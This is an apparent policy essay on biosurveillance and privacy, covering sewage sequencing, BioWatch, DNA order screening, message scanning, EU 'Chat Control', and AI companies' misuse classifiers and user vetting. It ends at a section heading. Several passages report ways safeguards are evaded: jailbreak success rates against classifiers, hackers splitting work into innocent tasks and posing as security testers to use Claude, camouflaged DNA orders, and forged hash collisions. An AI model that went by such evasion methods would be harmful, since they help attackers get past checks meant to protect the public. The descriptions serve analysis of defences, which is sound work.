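Viruses that infect people make up a tiny share of the genetic material in sewage, so a laboratory must read a huge number of fragments to find them. PREreview, a site for preprint reviews, describes a Missouri study that read about 1.1 billion fragments from each of 78 weekly samples and detected H5N1 bird flu in the spring of 2024. A sample that size should contain about 11 fragments of a virus that accounts for one fragment in 100 million, but if the virus accounts for only one in ten billion, the laboratory has about a 10% chance of seeing it in a given week.

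The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025) puts the cost of sequencing at about $3 per billion bases (letters of genetic code) on Illumina machines and about $300 on Oxford Nanopore machines. At 150 bases per read, sequencing one of the Missouri samples would cost roughly $500 on Illumina machines and $50,000 on Nanopore machines, excluding collection and analysis. Nanopore machines are useful mainly for swabs, which need much less sequencing and can give results within a day.

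More sequencing gives an earlier warning, but with diminishing returns. A laboratory that reads ten times as many fragments can detect a virus when a tenth as many people have it. That is about 3.3 doublings earlier, or 13 days if cases double every four days. Gaining another 13 days would require another tenfold increase in sequencing.

IFP's proposal for up to $100 million a year includes $44 million for swabs at 20 American airports and $10 million for testing aircraft wastewater at six. IFP estimates that the swabs would detect a new respiratory virus before 0.015% of air travellers had caught it, and the wastewater tests before 0.04% had. These estimates come from simulations, and no system has yet achieved them. If infections doubled every four days, the swabs would detect the virus about 24 days before 1% of travellers had caught it, but less than six days before the wastewater tests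 would. The swabs therefore look expensive for the time they gain, although the two methods are good at finding different pathogens.

The remaining $26 million of the itemised budget would pay for samples from patients who had tested negative for known diseases, and none of it for samples of city sewage. Omitting city sewage is a weakness against deliberate attacks, because a virus released in Ohio would infect many Americans before it appeared on incoming flights.

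Metagenomic monitoring was still small in 2026. The largest American wastewater sequencing network, CASPER, had released data on 1,206 samples from 27 sites, according to *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026). Biothreat Radar, the CDC's planned national system, was still a budget request in May. That month the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026) reported that money for the existing national sewage network, which covers more than 100 million people, would run out unless Congress provided more. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), by contrast, was planning "large investments" in biosurveillance, according to Wilkinson's September report, *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026).

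### BioWatch

DHS has built a national system to detect biological attacks before. It launched BioWatch in 2003 and installed the first air samplers within 80 days of the president's announcement. By 2015 the programme had about 600 samplers in more than 30 cities and cost nearly $87 million a year, close to the price of IFP's proposal. Staff collected the filters by hand, and laboratories used PCR to test them for five dangerous agents. Results took 12 to 36 hours.

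From 2003 through 2014, BioWatch raised 149 alarms, about one a month. None came from an attack or a threat to public health, according to the Government Accountability Office's 2015 audit, *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements*. In most cases, a test for the bacterium that causes rabbit fever had detected a harmless relative living in the environment. Scientists had no reason to find out how common this relative was before BioWatch.

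If 600 samplers had run every day for those 12 years, there would have been about one false alarm per 18,000 samples. That is a fairly low error rate. The problem was the base rate, meaning how common the target is among the things searched. BioWatch had no attacks to find in those years, so every alarm was bound to be false.

The National Academies recorded that DHS did not accept that these alarms were false positives, because the tests had detected real DNA. But detecting real DNA was not enough for a mayor to decide whether to evacuate. In 2005 an alarm in Washington led officials to consider closing the National Mall. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015) reports that health authorities disregarded that alarm and others, sometimes after hours of tense discussion. They were right each time, but a habit of disregarding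 alarms could be disastrous in a real attack.

DHS made the tests stricter in 2011 and 2012. After the last change, BioWatch raised no alarms through at least the end of 2014. Stricter tests can also miss real attacks, and DHS did not know how many BioWatch would miss. Its officials said the system could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. GAO found that DHS had not set the technical standards the system would need to meet to do this, and had not combined its test results and computer models to check the claim. DHS couldn't test the whole system directly because that would have meant releasing a live biological weapon in a city.

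BioWatch was still running in November 2026. Mauroni (2026) explains in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?* that nobody wanted to shut down a flawed system and then be blamed for an attack it might have detected. This reluctance is a form of lock-in. The samplers did little harm to privacy, so BioWatch might have seemed a no-regret measure, but it used money that could have paid for something better.

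Sewage monitoring has an important advantage over BioWatch because it finds real infections every week and its operators can see how well it works. They can also run realistic tests. In *Metagenomic analysis of sewage for surveillance of bacterial pathogens* (2024), Kohle, Petersen and colleagues flushed ten trillion harmless bacteria down a toilet and looked for them at a treatment plant serving 36,000 people.

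But a method that tests for everything will produce many more unexpected results than one that tests for five agents. The Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) describes a scare in 2025, when a contractor sequencing American sewage found pieces of the COVID-19 virus alongside apparently synthetic material. The contractor could not rule out "something malicious" and sent officials a highly technical report just before a holiday weekend. It took several days and urgent help from experts to establish that the material was laboratory contamination.

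The previous year, H5 influenza had appeared in sewage at several American sites. Investigators eventually traced it to milk-processing plants and water from washing farm vehicles. The tests had correctly found the virus but could not show whether it came from infected people or waste milk.

Simon Grimm of SecureBio, a non-profit that runs part of CASPER, argues in rebuilding.tech's *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing* that a quickly resolved false alarm does much less harm than a missed outbreak. That seems right, but to resolve a false alarm quickly, officials need at least to take a second sample, confirm the result with a different kind of test, and know in advance who may order the next step. In 2026, the Center for Health Security found no standard framework for this. Until there is one, officials will spend some of the days gained by faster sequencing deciding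 what the result means.

### What a sample can reveal about people

The most serious privacy risk is human DNA, because people leave it everywhere, can't change it and share much of it with their relatives. In 2023 a University of Florida team that had been studying sea turtles through DNA in the environment reported that it had also collected a great deal of human DNA, which it called "human genetic bycatch". Writing in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the researchers described recovering DNA from footprints in sand and from the air of a room in an animal hospital, with the permission of the people present. The DNA was complete enough to reveal ancestry and mutations linked to disease. Hunt reported in *Human DNA can now be pulled from thin air* that the team could also match some of it to individual volunteers.

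It would be much harder to pick out one person from the sewage of a million people than from the air of a small room. But metagenomic sequencing reads whatever is in the sample, including human DNA, so the laboratory has to remove the human sequences afterwards. America's main public archive of sequencing data offers software that does this. IFP and Grimm both want the federal government to issue guidance on removing human sequences before publication. Some groups are voluntarily more cautious. For nasal swabs from the Boston area, SecureBio's sample log links only to sequences that may come from viruses that infect humans.

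Cleaning the published data doesn't affect the original reads or the sample in the laboratory's freezer. Someone with access to the freezer could sequence the human DNA years later. A stronger rule, which neither proposal includes, would require laboratories to delete human reads before analysis and destroy samples after a fixed time.

Sewage monitoring also raises a privacy concern when it covers few people, because a positive sample can lead to individuals. In August 2020 the University of Arizona found the COVID-19 virus in the sewage of one dormitory, tested all 311 residents and found two who were infected. This was an excellent result for public health, but one round of tests had led from an anonymous sample to two named students. Samples from aircraft could be traced in a similar way, since an aircraft carries about as many people as that dormitory and the airline has a list of them.

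The obvious remedy is a minimum catchment size, such as several thousand people, and there is also a statistical argument for one. *Early detection of local SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks by wastewater surveillance* (Nauta, McManus and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations in which the concentration of virus in sewage varies even when the number of infected people stays the same. In a small building, one patient who sheds a lot of virus can look like an outbreak. But a minimum would exclude some of the most useful places to monitor, including hospitals, where people with new illnesses tend to go. No such minimum applies across current American practice, and SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* lists several individual New York hospitals among CASPER's sites.

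Sewage also contains traces of drugs, which researchers began testing for around the end of the 1990s, before the COVID-19 networks existed. In *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering*, Matus and Harrison (2026), who work for the American company Biobot, report that it now monitors opioids as well as dozens of pathogens. A health department can use the results to decide where to send overdose treatments. Police could also use them to decide which streets to patrol, and a landlord might want them for a single block of flats.

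Genetic sequencing can't detect cocaine, so a laboratory that only sequences has no drug data to hand over. But it could send the sample to a laboratory that runs the separate chemical test for the drug. A law could limit the use of sewage samples to public health, or at least bar police from using them. The federal proposals from IFP and Grimm include no such limit, and American courts might not impose one. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that police don't need a warrant to search rubbish left out for collection, and a judge could reason similarly about sewage.

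Links to other records currently do the least harm, mainly because the programmes publish so little detail. According to Grimm, the CDC often leaves out the flight, airport or county a sample came from, for fear of encouraging discrimination. He thinks this wastes valuable data and wants precise details to be compulsory. He also wants the government to clarify that pooled samples without human DNA fall outside HIPAA, the main American law on the privacy of medical records. The Center for Health Security wants sewage monitors and clinical laboratories to share data with each other.

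There are good reasons for each of these changes. Health officials can do more about a virus if they know which flight it arrived on, and a doctor's report of strange pneumonia cases would help them interpret an odd sewage result. But each change also makes it easier to work out whose infection it was. Grimm recommends mixing many people's samples before sequencing, which is a good remedy for swabs, but recording the flight number removes some of that protection if only a few passengers took part. IFP's proposed use of patients' samples also raises a question of consent, since those patients went for a diagnosis and did not volunteer for monitoring.

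### Checking orders for DNA

Sewage monitoring can detect a pathogen only after people have caught it, but screening orders for synthetic DNA might stop an attacker from making it. Someone who wants to build a virus without a natural sample generally has to buy its genetic material from a company that makes DNA to order. Screening these orders is one of the better opportunities to "surveil things, not people", though in practice screeners look at the customer as well as the DNA.

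The company first compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it closely matches one, an employee assesses whether the customer has a good reason for ordering it. A university virologist with a biosafety permit probably does, while an unknown buyer with a residential address may not. Companies may also verify new customers who order nothing suspicious.

An attacker can try to disguise an order for dangerous DNA. In an FBI-approved test, MIT researchers split up and camouflaged pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. AI can also redesign a toxin so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its function may stay the same. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that screening tools missed many such designs. After an update, the tools still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

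Customers also have reasons to want secrecy, since an order may reveal a drug company's plans years before it files a patent. SecureDNA, a non-profit, offers a screening service that doesn't see the order:

1. The DNA company's computer cuts the sequence into short overlapping pieces and disguises each one with a random number.
2. Several separate servers, each with part of a secret key, transform the disguised pieces. None of them can read the originals.
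3. The company's computer removes the random disguise, which leaves a code for each piece.
4. A database server compares these codes with the codes for dangerous sequences, which SecureDNA made with the same key.

The service learns almost nothing about a harmless order, and the company making the DNA never receives the list of dangerous sequences, which could help an attacker. The company still knows what it made and who bought it, though.

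US rules have been weak and changeable. A 2024 federal framework required researchers with government funding to buy from suppliers that screened, but did not restrict other customers. It covered sequences of at least 200 letters, and that minimum was due to fall to 50 in October 2026 to make it harder to avoid screening by splitting a sequence into shorter pieces. In May 2025 an executive order told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The scientists and technologists who wrote to Congress in June 2026 were still asking it to require suppliers to screen. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

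Customer records may contain a name, an employer, a delivery address and every DNA sequence the person has ordered. A competitor could use them to follow a company's research, and a government hostile to some field of biology could use them to list the people working in it. American guidance from 2010 recommended keeping orders for at least eight years, to match the time limit for prosecuting terrorism offences. Keeping records that long makes sense for investigations, but it also gives later governments at least eight years of orders to search.

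One company's records won't reveal an attacker who buys each piece of DNA from a different supplier. To catch that person before the last piece ships, somebody has to compare orders across companies, and the simplest way is to keep a central register of everyone who buys DNA. Suppliers could instead compare encrypted orders and reveal customers' names only when the pieces fit together into something dangerous. This would be much better for privacy, but it would also need every major supplier to take part.

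### Pathogens, products and persons

Testing a city's sewage monitors pathogens rather than people, as long as the laboratory discards the human DNA and nobody tests the samples for anything else. BioWatch also monitored pathogens, despite its faults. Screening orders for synthetic DNA monitors only a product if it is limited to checking the sequence, but checking and recording the buyer monitors a person. That affects only people who order synthetic DNA, a far smaller group than people who own a phone.

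Samples from a hospital, dormitory or aircraft are harder to classify, because officials can often combine them with a list of the people who were there. Testing patient samples monitors individuals unless the clinic removes every identifying detail before passing the samples on. Officials can detect an outbreak without watching individuals, but to stop it they may need to find out who is infected, which sewage samples don't show.

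## What follows from scanning everyone's messages and AI conversations?

When a scanning system flags a message, it also flags the person who sent it, however carefully a company designs the system. Sewage monitoring doesn't single people out this way, because each sample mixes traces of thousands of people. Most of the evidence on the effects of content scanning comes from the search for images of child sexual abuse, which large e-mail and messaging services have carried out for more than a decade. AI companies now use related techniques to find people who want help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

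### How a scanner recognises forbidden material

The simplest technique is to search for pictures that investigators have already confirmed as illegal. Software turns each picture into a string of numbers called a hash and compares it with a list of hashes of illegal pictures. With an exact hash such as MD5, changing a single pixel gives a completely different result, so services also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when somebody resizes or compresses the picture. PhotoDNA is the most widely used tool of this kind, according to a Commission evaluation on EU Monitor. Hash matching can't find a picture that is not on the list.

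Companies look for new pictures with classifiers, programs trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a picture is to belong to the forbidden category. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the photos, and the company closed his account and reported him. The New York Times found that the police had cleared him of any crime, but Google still refused to restore the account.

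Language models can judge a whole conversation, so they can often tell a novelist's murder plot from a real threat, which a list of forbidden words can't do. But a request may be dangerous only because of who makes it. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can ask the same question about a toxin, and a model reading the text can't tell which of them wrote it.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) shows how much the accuracy of scanning varies. In 2024 Google's reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that fingerprint matching had flagged, or 0.54%. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, reported an error rate of 13% for new abuse images and grooming (approaching a child online in order to abuse them), down from 20% a year earlier. Meta reported 0.12%, but that counts only items it restored after users appealed,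 and some wrongly accused users never appeal. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate.

### A billion messages

These percentages are shares of the alarms. Predicting how many alarms a scanner will raise also requires knowing what share of harmless messages it flags and what share of all messages are harmful.

Suppose a service carries a billion messages and one in a million is harmful. Its scanner catches 99% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will flag 990 of the 1,000 harmful messages and about a million harmless ones, so only about one flagged message in 1,000 will be harmful.

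The assumed base rate is realistic. Microsoft identified about 26,000 items of abuse material among the 9.6 billion it processed worldwide in 2024, or 2.7 per million.

A second review helps a lot. If reviewers confirm 99% of the harmful messages and mistakenly confirm 1% of the harmless ones, 980 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones remain. But a million checks at one minute each would take nearly 17,000 hours, and in almost all of them a stranger would be reading a private message that contained nothing illegal. The review also helps less if reviewers make the same mistakes as the scanner. For example, someone who sees a photo of a naked toddler without its context may be no better than the software at judging whether it is abusive.

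Fingerprint matching raises far fewer false alarms. Combining Google's error rate with Microsoft's base rate suggests, very roughly, that it wrongly flags at most one harmless item in 50 million, or 20 in a billion messages. But it finds only known images, so if half of the harmful messages contain one, it will find 495 of them.

| Method | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
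|---|---|---|---|
| One scan with 0.1% false positives | 990 | about 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| The same scan and a second review | 980 | about 10,000 | 9% |
| Fingerprint matching, half of the images known | 495 | 20 | 96% |

Only 13% of Yubo's alarms were wrong, which is probably consistent with the first row because grooming is much more common on an app full of teenagers than in ordinary e-mail. If one conversation in 1,000 on Yubo involved grooming, a scanner that caught 99% of the cases and wrongly flagged about 0.015% of harmless conversations would produce that error rate. On a service where the base rate was one in a million, the same scanner would raise about 150 false alarms for every correct one. A classifier's good results on one service are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on everyone's messages.

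### What the reports lead to

When American companies find abuse material, they report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to police around the world. Germany received 205,728 reports in 2024. Its Federal Criminal Police Office judged that only about half described something criminal under German law.

Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, puts the real error rate at 50% to 75% in *Chat control evaluation report*, citing German police and a former EU commissioner. That range overstates the scanners' mistakes, because a company may correctly find material that is illegal in the United States but legal in Germany. Sweden also told the Commission that some reports describe no crime under its law. The distinction may not matter much to someone whose private photos a police officer has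 looked at.

It is harder to find out how many children the reports protect. Austria recorded 18,276 reports in 2024 and identified six children from those that came through NCMEC. Denmark recorded 10,918 reports, opened 2,097 cases and identified 105 children. Finland recorded 13,954 reports and identified 1,045 children. Countries count too differently to be ranked by these numbers, and some include children whom police found in other ways. The counts also leave out offenders whom police caught with old images.

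Police capacity also limits the benefit. Sweden needed a national operation in 2023 to deal with neglected reports dating back to 2018. More alarms, especially less accurate ones, could delay police work on the most urgent cases.

According to Breyer, the Commission concluded that it had too little data to say definitively whether the scanning was proportionate, and that it could not clearly link convictions to companies' reports. It added that there was no sign the scanning was disproportionate. Breyer argues that lawmakers should have to show that an intrusion works before making it permanent. This is a good argument against making the scanning permanent, but missing data don't prove that the reports are useless, and a single report can lead police to a child who is still being abused.

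### Scanning before encryption

End-to-end encryption prevents a messaging company from scanning messages on its own servers, because the company carries only scrambled data. Reports to NCMEC about EU users from chat, messaging and e-mail services fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC partly blames the spread of encryption.

Client-side scanning gets around this by checking a message on the user's own phone, before the phone encrypts it or after it decrypts it. The encryption itself still works, but it is meant to let only the sender and recipient learn what a message contains, and a scanner that reports matches tells someone else. In 2021 a group of cryptographers and security researchers argued that this amounts to bulk interception spread across every device, as the anoni.net community (2026) recounts in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat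 Control*. The scanner also gives hackers something new to attack, and criminals can study it until they learn how to avoid it.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and has them taken down, defends matching known images. In November 2025 it argued that services already do this successfully without sacrificing users' privacy, according to the anoni.net community. The charity is right about accuracy, and matching reveals very little about a picture that isn't on the list. Its defence is strongest for a scanner that only blocks known images without reporting anyone. It is weaker for a scanner that reports users to the police, and it doesn't cover classifiers that search for new material.

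Apple made the most serious attempt to build such a system for a mass market. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would compare photos with known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Staff would see nothing until an account had about 30 matches, and would then check the pictures before reporting anyone. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

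The threshold explains most of this confidence. If each harmless photo had a one in a million chance of matching by accident, a library of 10,000 photos would average 0.01 false matches, and 30 would be practically impossible. But the calculation assumes that errors are accidental and independent. Within two weeks of Apple's announcement, researchers had extracted the matching software from iPhones and created harmless-looking pictures with the same fingerprint as a different image. Someone could send such pictures to an enemy to trigger false matches. Apple had planned further checks to catch this. It postponed the project in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. It later said that scanning for one kind of content would open the door to bulk surveillance.

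Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator Ofcom require services to use approved technology to find abuse material, even in private messages, though ministers said Ofcom would not do so for encrypted services until it was technically feasible. In December 2025 the government also said it wanted to use detection software on children's phones to make it impossible for them to take, share or view nude images. A phone that blurs a picture and reports nothing is a much smaller threat to privacy than Apple's plan, but limiting the software to children would still mean age checks for everyone.

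### Europe's temporary permission

EU confidentiality rules began covering e-mail and messaging apps in December 2020, which left companies without a clear legal basis for scanning messages. Regulation 2021/1232, adopted in July 2021, gave companies a temporary exemption for voluntary scanning. The exemption was due to end in August 2024, but lawmakers extended it to 3 April 2026.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the exemption by another two years. According to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, Parliament wanted the exemption to end in August 2027 and would have allowed searches for new images or grooming only after a concrete report about a particular case. Member states insisted on the Commission's version, and the talks failed. On 26 March 2026 Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228.

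The head of the EU police agency Europol was gravely concerned about how the end of the scanning exemption would affect investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. Its lapse might have shown whether that fear was justified, but Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next day that they would keep scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue to voluntarily*. The journalist Andre Meister called this illegal in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026). A legal safeguard gives users little protection if the largest companies can ignore it for months, apparently without penalty.

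The exemption returned in late July after Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, got it through with a political manoeuvre. Cyprus Mail's *Only one Cyprus MEP votes against controls on chat platforms* (2026) likened the manoeuvre to Byzantine procedure. The new law, Regulation 2026/1881, runs until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages.

Negotiators have been working on permanent rules, which critics call "Chat Control". The Commission's proposal of May 2022 would have let authorities order services to scan everyone's messages, including encrypted ones, which in practice meant client-side scanning. Parliament rejected this in 2023. The Council, which represents the member states, dropped compulsory scanning in November 2025.

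Parliament favours compulsory searches, but only of suspects, while the Council favours letting companies choose whether to search everybody. Parliament's negotiators want a judge to approve each search and limit it to known images. At least nine member states want companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming. Markéta Gregorová, the Greens' negotiator, told Rudl (2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*) that courts would strike down any law permitting mass surveillance. The Council's own lawyers have also called it unlawful to scan private communications without suspicion.

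Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that the Council fears searching only individual suspects would uncover less abuse material. This fear is reasonable, because the main advantage of scanning everyone is finding people nobody suspected. The member states also point out that police can already get a suspect's data from a service. So Parliament's model protects innocent people but gives up most of what scanning adds to ordinary police work. Given the base-rate figures, a possible compromise, which neither side has adopted, is to allow fingerprint matching for everyone but classifiers only for suspects. This would produce few false alarms, but it would not satisfy anyone who objects to suspicionless searches on principle.

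In June, EU institutions provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the law. Ireland, which holds the Council presidency, has proposed dropping the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning, according to a document leaked on 1 December. The German Bar Association warns that this could let companies introduce client-side scanning (Reuter, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, 2026). In an open letter, nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning (Breyer, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, 2026).

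The governments' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a new negotiating mandate. Negotiators hope to finish on 8 December, but Reuter thinks this is far from certain. If they fail, the temporary law continues until 2028.

### Conversations with AI

An AI company normally has to process a user's words in readable form for its model to answer, so scanning a chatbot conversation doesn't require breaking encryption between two people. But people tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and scanning means the company also checks those words for signs of misuse.

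Companies mostly scan in layers to keep costs down. In 2025, OpenAI described a system for biological threats in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model judges whether the content is dangerous. Anthropic trains classifiers on artificial conversations generated from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. In a 2025 test, these classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around its model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, and raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that an improved version refused about 0.05% of real traffic.

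On a service with a billion messages a day, 0.05% would still be 500,000 refusals. That is tolerable when a student only has to rephrase a question about bacteria, but it would not be if every refusal led to a police report. If one conversation in a billion came from a capable person planning a biological attack, a scanner with the error rates in the example above would raise about a million false alarms for each planner it found.

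OpenAI said in August 2025 that it sends conversations about plans to harm others to a small team of reviewers, who may contact police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It did not refer self-harm cases to police, out of respect for users' privacy. Two months earlier, it had banned a Canadian user over violent conversations. Staff considered telling the police but decided the case didn't meet their threshold. In February 2026, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI then loosened its criteria for referring cases to police.

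The scanner worked in this case, and the hard decision came afterwards. A lower threshold might have prompted the police to intervene, but it would also have applied to everyone else who wrote something similar. If one in 10,000 of a billion users wrote such things, police would have 100,000 people to assess, nearly all of them harmless. Some people might also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts they would never act on.

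Anthropic and OpenAI both report having stopped attacks. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it had disrupted a Chinese state-sponsored group that used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. The hackers had split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude they were testing a client's security. Anthropic closed their accounts, warned the victims and informed the authorities, but the group had already broken into a few of its targets. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including groups of hackers, fraudsters and propagandists. It also sent the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children 75,027 reports of child abuse material in the first half of 2025, about 80 times as many as in the first half of 2024.

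These accounts come from the companies themselves, which can't count the misuse they missed. They are still better evidence of usefulness than the American phone-records programme ever produced. But they mainly cover cybercrime and influence campaigns, in which attackers use a service repeatedly and victims can confirm the harm. Someone planning a biological attack might need only a few answers.

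The Claude case also shows why monitoring tends to grow. A scanner that checks one message at a time will miss an attack split into harmless pieces, so the company has to keep messages and connect them across days and accounts. Under the policies Anthropic published in 2025, it could keep rule-breaking conversations for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. If users allowed it to train models on their chats, it kept those chats for up to five years. Google kept human-reviewed Gemini chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted them.

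OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. But in May 2025, a judge ordered it to preserve them as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times and other publishers. The general requirement to preserve new chats lasted until September. Millions of people had deleted chats expecting them to disappear. The lawsuit had nothing to do with AI misuse, and OpenAI's deletion policy could be overridden without any official acting in bad faith.

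Companies can learn about misuse without staff reading everyone's chats. Anthropic's Clio system has a model summarise each conversation without identifying details, groups similar summaries and shows analysts only groups above a minimum size. It found a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam. To close those accounts, though, Anthropic had to trace the group back to its members, so ordinary users stay anonymous only as long as the company chooses. Clio is also poor at finding a lone attacker, because the minimum group size hides isolated cases.

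Some business customers can arrange for a provider to keep no record of their conversations. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, goes further and processes AI requests on servers designed so that even Apple's staff can't see the data. A company could run a misuse scanner inside such a system and release only the conversations the scanner flags. This would reduce the risk of leaks and of staff reading conversations out of curiosity, but users would still need to know what the scanner was looking for.

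### A target list that nobody can read

Nobody can tell from a list of image fingerprints which pictures it covers, and publishing the pictures would usually be a crime, so the public has to trust whoever compiled the list. If an agency added the fingerprint of a protest poster, the scanner would find the poster as reliably as it finds abuse images, and phone owners would notice no difference. PhotoDNA's licence allows its use only for detecting child sexual abuse, but the algorithm can match other images too.

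Apple had planned to include only fingerprints that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied independently. This would have made it harder for one government to add other material, though two allied governments could still have agreed to do so. Apple also promised to publish a code that outsiders could use to check that every phone had the same list. This check would have exposed a list aimed at one person, but not a poster's fingerprint added to every phone's list.

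Fingerprint matching has spread beyond child abuse. In 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube openly agreed to share fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. Many people would approve of that extension, but it also shows how little technical work is needed to add a new target.

A classifier is even harder to inspect, because its target is spread across millions of learned numbers. If the scanner is a language model, changing its target may only require editing a sentence of its instructions. A scanner that looks for "requests for help in making a pathogen" could look for "requests for help in organising a strike" the next morning, and could also search old conversations if the company had kept them. An outside auditor could read the instructions and test the model if the company had to show every change. Without that requirement, users can't tell whether a scanner introduced to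 find biological weapons is also looking for other things.

Scanning also misses models that people download and run at home, though a government could require cloud providers to scan the use of models they host. Scanning improves safety most while the best closed models have dangerous capabilities that downloadable models lack. If that lead is only a matter of months, the protection will fade quickly. After that, scanning will still catch careless criminals and people who don't know how to run a model themselves, but the most capable attackers will have switched to downloaded models while companies continue to monitor everyone else.

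## What is lost when people must prove who they are?

AI companies have begun to check who their users are, because scanning a question often can't reveal whether the person asking it is dangerous. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that no developer it knew of had yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of its best hacking models. It now offers a restricted version of its strongest model to the public and a less restricted version to people it has vetted.

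### Four different claims

The most familiar identity check confirms a person's legal name. It helps against impersonation, because a scammer who can clone an executive's voice usually can't produce the executive's passport. It also gives the police someone to look for after a crime, but it doesn't show what a person is planning.

Many services need to know only an attribute of the user, such as age. An age check can keep children away from chatbots that might harm them, but any adult attacker will pass it.

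In a bot swarm, one operator runs thousands of accounts that pose as separate people. To stop this, a website has to check that a different person is behind each account, but not who that person is. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a way for users to prove this without revealing their identity. They acknowledge that the credentials don't prevent impersonation, since a holder can still pretend to be somebody else. A holder can also hand an account over to an AI system, though only one account instead of thousands.

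A company wants proof that someone is an approved professional, such as a penetration tester, who breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission, before giving them access to dangerous capabilities. This keeps out strangers, but it doesn't stop insiders. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory, who would have passed almost any professional check. Neither scanning nor any of these checks works on downloaded models.

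Much of the loss of privacy comes from identity checks that collect more information than their purpose requires. A website checking whether a visitor is over 18 often asks for a passport, which also reveals the visitor's name, birthplace and document number.

### How AI companies check their users

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced its "Verified Organization" check, which requires developers to send a government ID, and sometimes a selfie, to use some of its advanced models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) links the check to the company's earlier decision to remove certain users in China and North Korea. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, each person can verify only one account or organization, which makes it harder for a banned user to come back.

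Anthropic asks for similar documents in a small number of cases. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that another company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them through Persona's platform, and a valid legal demand may require either company to disclose them. Persona also handles age verification for ChatGPT, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. A single breach at Persona could therefore expose users of both chatbots.

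Both AI companies require physical documents and refuse digital ID cards. This is odd, because Adler and Hitzig were at OpenAI when they warned that AI can fake a selfie of someone holding a driving licence. Many digital IDs carry a cryptographic signature, which is much harder to forge than a photo.

Vetted access goes further. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that is open only to approved security and life-science users, although it is the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2. For security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

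- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware. It is the only tier open to individuals.
- Red Team Access covers authorised break-ins and the writing of attack tools, for up to 75 people in an organisation. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers.
- Specialized Access covers tests on systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

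OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. OpenAI says individuals must pass an identity check, pay for a subscription and register a physical security key. The key matters because anyone who steals a vetted account also gets its privileges.

These programmes affect far fewer people than scanning does, since anyone who wants help with homework or ordinary programming doesn't have to apply. But the programmes are used in addition to scanning. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it keep their data for safety monitoring, so it can connect a suspicious conversation with a verified name.

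Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing would reach more people. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. To find out which customers were foreign, providers would have had to ask Americans for information too. Part of the proposal rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked a year later. Such a rule might expose a hostile group training a model under a false name, but it would be much less useful against someone who rents a few hours of computing to run an existing model, or who buys through a respectable-looking front company.

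### Who can't get through

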